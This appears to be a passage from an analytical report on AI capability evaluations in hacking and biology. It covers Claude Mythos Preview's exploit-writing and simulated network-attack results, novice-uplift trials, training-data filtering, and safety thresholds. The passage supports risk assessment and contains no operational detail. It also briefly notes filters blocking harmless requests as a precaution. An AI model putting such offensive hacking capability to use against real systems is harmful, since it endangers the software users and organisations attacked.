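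But models won't improve with time unless developers find a way to train the missing ability. Learning on the job may be a lasting gap. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reported in July that models showed little sign of learning from experience when they repeatedly played *Earthborne Rangers*, a complex board game. Newer models may do better, as they did on ARC-AGI-3, but a model that keeps repeating its mistakes isn't much use at work, however well it scores on tests.

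Weak judgement and expensive feedback together explain these results best, and each makes the other worse. A researcher with good judgement needs fewer experiments because they can discard most bad ideas before testing them. A model with poor judgement can compensate in mathematics by trying a thousand proofs, but a thousand large training runs would cost too much. If this is right, AI should automate research fastest where experiments are small and cheap, as in FrontierML, and judgement should matter most in deciding which results from small experiments are worth a large one.

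## Whether general skill becomes dangerous ability in hacking and biology

An AI system can be very good at one dangerous kind of work even if it falls short at most paid work. Hacking resembles the mathematics and programming that developers train AI systems for most, because it consists largely of reading and writing code and a computer can usually check whether an attack has worked. Making a biological weapon requires skilled manual work, with slow and ambiguous feedback. If general skill turns into dangerous ability, it should therefore do so sooner in hacking than in biology, as it has so far.

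### Where Claude Mythos Preview's hacking ability came from

On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a general-purpose language model, and limited access to selected organisations because of the model's hacking ability. Carlini, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview’s cybersecurity capabilities*, write that the company did not explicitly train the model to hack, and that the ability "emerged as a downstream consequence of general improvements in code, reasoning, and autonomy". Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), on the programme for those organisations, gives much the same explanation.

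Mythos Preview turned flaws in the Firefox browser into working exploits (programs that use a flaw to make software do something it shouldn't) 181 times. The previous model, Claude Opus 4.6, was about two months older and had done so only twice in several hundred attempts. Anthropic engineers with no formal security training asked Mythos Preview to find a serious flaw overnight and had a complete, working exploit the next morning.

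Outsiders can't confirm Anthropic's explanation, because they can't see what the model trained on. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) lists public web text, public and private datasets, and text from other models, followed by "substantial post-training". It doesn't specify how much of this material concerned security.

Even if Anthropic set no hacking tasks, its model's training text will have included a great deal about hacking. The commentator Davi Ottenheimer argues that models find flaws by knowing what the fix looks like, because their training text includes huge amounts of public code and its patches. That would be a narrower skill than general reasoning. Carlini and colleagues point out that a model can't have memorised a flaw nobody knew about, and Mythos Preview found thousands of those. But it could still have learned to recognise common types of mistake from many examples. Ottenheimer's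 account is less convincing for exploits, because knowing how to repair a flaw isn't enough to know how to exploit it.

Anthropic could test its explanation by training a smaller model without security tasks and texts. Without such an experiment, outsiders can only check whether hacking scores rose along with general scores.

Mythos Preview was ahead of schedule by roughly similar amounts in general ability and hacking. According to *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two*, Anthropic made general progress in two months that would normally take at least six, which puts the model four to six months ahead. On hacking tests it was about seven months ahead. Heavy training on hacking alone should have produced a much wider gap. But the estimates are too uncertain to rule out some special training in hacking, and more effort on everything, including security, would produce the same pattern.

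Anthropic also has an interest in how people see the model. The security expert Bruce Schneier, in *On Anthropic's Mythos Preview and Project Glasswing*, called the announcement "very much a PR play". Anthropic's explanation is still plausible, mainly because programming and hacking rely on such similar skills. Fixing a flaw and exploiting it both require understanding how the code can go wrong, and Carlini and colleagues say the same improvements made the model better at both. Because of this overlap, the result is good evidence that training in programming carries over to hacking, but weak evidence of an ability that would carry over to biology.

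### Writing exploits and finding flaws

An attacker has to find a flaw and then write an exploit for it, and the evidence about Mythos Preview is much stronger for writing exploits than for finding flaws. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) combined about fifteen hacking benchmarks, most of which measure exploit-writing, into one index. On that index, Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025, with a 90% range of 3 to 13 months, and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was two to three months ahead. Some people had thought the two models were equally good, partly because both scored close to the maximum on the older benchmarks and partly because some testers had used an early version of Mythos Preview.

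*Measuring LLMs’ ability to develop exploits* (Cheng, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) reports results on two harder benchmarks that appeared in the following weeks. ExploitGym covers 898 real flaws that developers have since patched. ExploitBench covers 41 flaws in Chrome's V8 and gives its top mark for full control of the program. The table also includes a simulated company network from the AI Security Institute's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, in which a full attack takes 32 steps.

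| Test | Claude Opus 4.6 | Claude Mythos Preview |
|---|---|---|
| Firefox: working exploits | 2 | 181 |
| ExploitGym: flaws exploited as intended | 15 of 898 | 157 of 898 |
| ExploitBench: full control | 0 of 41 | 21 of 41 |
| Simulated network: average steps completed | 16 of 32 | 22 of 32 |
| Simulated network: full attacks completed | 0 of 10 | 3 of 10 |

The last two rows come from the same attempts. Mythos Preview completed about 40% more steps than its predecessor, and it finished the attack in three attempts out of ten, while its predecessor never did. Something similar may explain the exploit results. If an exploit needed ten independent steps and all of them had to work, raising the reliability of each step from 66% to 84% would raise the success rate from 1.7% to 17.5%, the increase seen on ExploitGym. A broad but moderate gain in programming could therefore look like a sudden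 new ability, and it would have the same practical effect for an attacker.

ExploitGym's count also somewhat understates the danger, because it includes only successes that use the flaw the designers had in mind. Mythos Preview broke in on 226 tasks when Cheng and colleagues also counted other flaws, and a real attacker could use any flaw that worked.

Contamination can't explain all of this. Cheng and colleagues also tested Anthropic's models on 12 smart contracts (programs that hold and move digital money) whose flaws became public only after the models' training data ended. Mythos Preview was the only model to exploit all 12, and it took $35 million in simulated money, about $15 million more than the next best model. The dollar gap is a poor measure of relative ability, because one or two valuable contracts can account for most of it.

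The gain in finding flaws is harder to establish, because no public benchmark measured it well. Epoch AI found that 21 organisations recorded 142% more serious flaws than the 2025 baseline in April and 262% more in May. But these organisations were also searching much harder. Anthropic had offered up to $100 million in free use of the model, and a thousand searches of the operating system OpenBSD had cost it under $20,000. At that price, the credits would pay for about five million searches. An older model might have found many of the same flaws if someone had spent as much on running it.

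The curl project provides some evidence that earlier AI tools could already find the kinds of flaws that Mythos Preview finds. Curl is one of the most heavily audited code libraries, and its maintainers had reportedly run several AI scanners on it before they got access to Mythos Preview. The new model found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms. Curl's lead maintainer saw no evidence that it found more advanced problems than earlier tools had. Epoch AI concludes that AI was already very good at finding flaws.

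However, the curl test can't show that Mythos Preview is no better at searching, because earlier tools may already have removed nearly every flaw, leaving almost nothing for even a perfect searcher to find. There is stronger support for Epoch AI's claim that the model raises fewer false alarms and is better at judging how serious a flaw is. Both improvements save people a lot of time. In Anthropic's own check of 198 reports, human experts agreed exactly with the model's severity rating 89% of the time.

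### Attacks on simulated networks

Benchmarks that test single flaws leave out most of what an intruder does, so the AI Security Institute built whole networks for models to attack. A human expert would need an estimated 20 hours to attack the first network from start to finish, and Mythos Preview was the first model to complete the attack. On separate expert-level tasks, which no model could complete before April 2025, Mythos Preview succeeded 73% of the time.

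Three successes in ten attempts is compatible with a true success rate anywhere from about 7% to 65%. The networks were also easier to attack than most real targets, because they had no defenders and the test did not penalize a model for actions that would have set off an alarm. The institute concluded that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended company systems once it had access to them, but that it was not known whether it would succeed against well-defended ones. A higher token limit might also change the result, because the model was still making progress when it reached the limit of 100 million tokens.

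In April the model failed to complete the institute's second network, Cooling Tower. ARY News' *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests* reports that the model completed it in 3 of 10 attempts when the institute repeated the test in May. Epoch AI attributes the change to the version of the model, since the institute had first tested an early one. Anyone who used the April result to rule out such attacks would have been wrong within weeks.

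Tests of hacking skill are close to real hacking. Mythos Preview wrote exploits for real programs, and in ten cases it took complete control of fully patched software. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra later found and exploited two previously unknown flaws in V8, Chrome's JavaScript engine. These results are themselves examples of a dangerous ability, but they don't show how much damage an attacker could do against people who are defending themselves.

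### Virology on paper

The best-known written test of dangerous biological skill is the Virology Capabilities Test, which Götting and colleagues published in 2025. It tests practical knowledge of how to fix failed experiments, which virologists usually learn in the lab. Because the designers left out explicitly hazardous material, *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes the test as a measure of risk-relevant knowledge rather than of the ability to carry out an attack. The report's results cover only part of the test because 172 of the 279 questions in the version it used require images.

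By early 2025 OpenAI's o3 was outscoring 94% of expert virologists on questions in their own specialties, according to METR (2026). But a model's score doesn't show how much it would help a person. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) gave beginners the virology test and seven other sets of tasks. Some had only the internet, while others could also use models including o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro and, later in the study, Claude Opus 4.

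Each virology question lists between 4 and 10 statements, and an answer counts only if it picks out exactly the true ones. A random guess would be right about once in 16 tries with four statements and once in 1,024 with ten. Beginners with the internet got 5.1% of the questions right, which may be little better than guessing. Experts without language models got 22.2%, and beginners with language models got 27.7%. On a similar test about human pathogens, the scores were 10.4%, 31.0% and 41.3%, in the same order.

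Zhang, Knight and colleagues report that models made beginners 4.16 times more accurate across all eight sets of tasks, but this figure is a ratio of odds. Accuracy itself rose from about 5% to over 17%, or roughly three and a half times. Only ten people took the written tests, and they alternated between working with and without models, so the size of the effect may not hold for beginners in general. The comparison with experts also somewhat favors the beginners, who had ample time, while the experts had 15 to 30 minutes per question.

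The models often did better alone than when beginners used them. On a molecular biology test, beginners with models scored 25.3%, experts 32.5% and the best model by itself 49.2%. The beginners were evidently overruling good answers or asking poor questions, so where the danger consists of answering questions, the user limited performance more than the model did.

The exception was a long virology exercise, in which beginners with models scored 53.4% and those without scored 58.2%, a difference too small to mean much. Everyone had received the key scientific paper. The simplest explanation is that models help beginners mostly by finding the relevant knowledge, so they help little when beginners already have it. But the researchers also left out part of the instructions by mistake, so the exercise is weak evidence.

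### The same skills in a laboratory

Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, ran the largest test so far of whether such help is useful to people working with real equipment. In the summer of 2025 they recruited 153 people with almost no laboratory experience and randomly assigned 76 to use the internet alone and 77 to use the internet plus leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the filters that normally block dangerous requests. The models included Claude Opus 4, Gemini 2.5 and o3, with GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 added when they were released.

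The participants worked alone for eight weeks, in up to 39 sessions of four hours. Nobody gave them instructions or told them which materials to use. The three core tasks were to keep human cells alive, assemble pieces of DNA, and produce a harmless laboratory virus. The staff who judged the results didn't know which group a sample came from.

| Outcome | With language models | Internet only |
|---|---|---|
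| Completed all three core tasks | 5.2% | 6.6% |
| Completed the cell task | 68.8% | 55.3% |
| Completed the cell task, among those who attended nearly every session | 79.7% | 62.5% |

Four people with models and five without completed all three tasks. The models probably helped with the cell task, which people who had them finished about six days sooner. People with models also got further on 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked. When Hong, Kleinman and colleagues pooled all the tasks, they estimated that models made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a 95% range from 0.74 to 2.62.

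The trial is good evidence against a very large effect, such as a fivefold increase, but not against a moderate one. The researchers had planned for success rates of about 19% and 40%, but so few people succeeded in either group that the comparison lost most of its statistical power. At the usual 5% significance threshold, a trial like this would find no significant effect 95% of the time if models made no difference, and 64% of the time if they doubled the odds of completing the core tasks, so the null result should only slightly shift anyone's opinion about which is true.

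Both studies used models from much the same period, so better AI can't explain the gap between beginners' results on paper and at the bench. The gap exists partly because written advice is a poor way to teach manual skill. Both groups rated YouTube the most helpful resource, above any single model. It also exists partly because beginners can't tell when a model is wrong. In the DNA task, people with models submitted their first requests sooner but were no more likely to request the right things, because the models often recommended incorrect sequences and materials, errors an expert might have noticed.

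Poor use of the models may also have mattered, since 40% of the group never showed a model a picture of their work. But people who used the models more didn't do better at the cell task, which suggests that more use alone wouldn't have closed the gap.

Some of these obstacles will last longer than others. Errors in DNA design arise in work done on computers, and models have improved quickly at such work. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) reports that AI agents have outperformed the median expert at designing DNA fragments and at laboratory-automation tasks. GovAI's *Coding Agents Are Changing the Biosecurity Risk Landscape* adds that general agents can now run some biological design software by themselves. Training in programming may carry over to this part of biology much as it did to hacking. The need for manual skill should remain an obstacle for longer, unless automated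 laboratories replace manual work.

The trial also left out much of what a real weapon-maker would face, including obtaining materials and equipping a laboratory, and it tested only beginners. Scientists from neighbouring fields already have the manual skills and can recognise bad advice, so a model that supplies the missing knowledge may help them more than beginners. METR's post, by one of the trial's authors, calls for studies of expert teams but expects them to be much harder to run.

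Most experts and forecasters had expected a larger effect, and METR reports that several people lowered their estimates of the risk somewhat. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, forecasters judged that a human-caused outbreak would be twice as likely if a future trial found a fivefold effect. They evidently think that a lack of laboratory skill is only one of several obstacles to causing an outbreak.

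### Taking the knowledge out of training

In *Deep Ignorance* (2025), O'Brien, Casper and colleagues tested whether general skill makes up for dangerous biological knowledge that a developer leaves out of training. They used automatic filters to remove text related to biological threats from the training data, then compared 6.9-billion-parameter models trained from scratch on the filtered data with models trained on the unfiltered data.

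The filtered models knew much less about biological threats, though the researchers observed no loss in unrelated abilities, so general skill did not restore the missing knowledge. The filtering also held up against further training on up to 300 million tokens of text about biological threats, far more than earlier safeguards had withstood. A person who downloads such a model can't easily undo the filtering, whereas a few dozen steps of extra training are often enough to remove a learned habit of refusing.

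But the filtered models could still use the dangerous information when someone put it in the prompt or a search tool found it. They kept the general ability to read a technical text and apply it. This fits the result of the virology exercise in which everybody received the key paper. Removing text from training takes away what a model can recall, and it protects best where the information is hard to find elsewhere.

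A larger model might work out some of the missing facts from the ordinary biology that the filter leaves in, which a model with 6.9 billion weights could not do. The limited evidence on size suggests otherwise. In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) removed medical text as a harmless stand-in for dangerous knowledge, and found that filtering became more effective as models grew. Their largest filtered model was about as poor at medicine as an unfiltered one trained with 7,000 times less computation. But all their models were tiny by the standards of 2026, and none had the reasoning training that lets a frontier model derive an answer over many steps. The experiments show that knowledge doesn't return by itself in small models, but they don't rule out that a model able to prove new theorems could rediscover a laboratory method.

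Hacking knowledge would be much harder to filter out of training data than dangerous virology, which is a small and fairly distinct body of text. Writing an exploit mostly requires knowing how software works, and a developer who removed that knowledge would probably ruin the model's ability to program. If Anthropic's explanation of Mythos Preview is right, leaving out texts about attacks wouldn't be enough.

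### From a score to a decision

Several AI companies have safety policies that define capability thresholds, which are dangerous levels of ability, and specify what the company will do if a model reaches one. For example, a model crosses Anthropic's threshold for AI research if it compresses two years of progress into one. No benchmark measures this directly, so staff have to judge from a mixture of evidence.

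For biology, Anthropic uses automated tests, experts who try to get dangerous help from the model, and trials in which people write plans with and without it. Zhang, Knight and colleagues note that in 2025, trials with beginners contributed to Anthropic's decision to put Claude Opus 4 under stricter safeguards. Mythos Preview was more capable, but Anthropic judged that with safeguards in place, the risk from known biological and chemical weapons remained "very low but not negligible". It also concluded that the model had not crossed the threshold for AI research, though with less confidence than for any earlier model.

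The hacking results had the largest effect on the release, but the policy didn't require Anthropic to restrict the model. Anthropic made that decision separately, after seeing what the model could do. A written threshold is useful only for dangers that somebody has defined. Anthropic has since opened access in steps, and in October 2026 it introduced three tiers for security professionals. The filters on its general models continued to block some harmless requests as a precaution.

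Written tests used to make such decisions easier. According to METR's post, as long as models did worse than experts on biology benchmarks, companies could use the scores to help rule out a danger. Once models passed the experts, the scores no longer settled whether a model was dangerous, because the tests measure knowledge that a weapon-maker needs but that isn't enough to succeed. A model that can't answer basic questions about viruses won't be much help to a beginner who depends on it for everything, but even one that answers them all may be of little help, as the laboratory trial suggests.

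Suppose, for illustration, that a model has a 10% chance of being dangerous in a beginner's hands before it is tested. Suppose also that a dangerous model would beat the experts on the written test 95% of the time, and that a harmless one would do so 60% of the time because the test leaves out the manual work. If the model beats the experts, the probability that it is dangerous rises only to 15%. If it doesn't, the probability falls to 1.4%.

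A low score is only that reassuring if the test brings out everything the model can do. If poor prompts or refusals halved both pass rates, a low score would leave the probability at nearly 8%. In the long virology exercise, Zhang, Knight and colleagues scored refusals as zero, which made an unwilling model look incapable. Anthropic avoids this in some tests by using a version of the model without safeguards. Cooling Tower shows that a failure can easily reflect the version tested. A filtered model would do badly on a virology exam taken from memory but much better with a search tool, so testers need to give a model the documents and software that a real user would have.

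In hacking, unlike in biology, a high score can demonstrate dangerous ability almost directly, as when a model takes control of fully patched software that people use every day. A low score is less reassuring than in biology, because an attacker can run the model thousands of times and needs only one success.

For biology, companies must rely on slow, expensive trials. The laboratory trial cost $1.9 million and took four people more than a year, and four new frontier models came out while it was running. METR's post proposes a trial about every six months, with benchmarks to cover the models released in between. This can work for a company that runs its model on its own computers, since it can tighten the safeguards if a trial shows that the model is dangerous. A company that lets people download its model can't tighten them after release, so it would need the trial results first.
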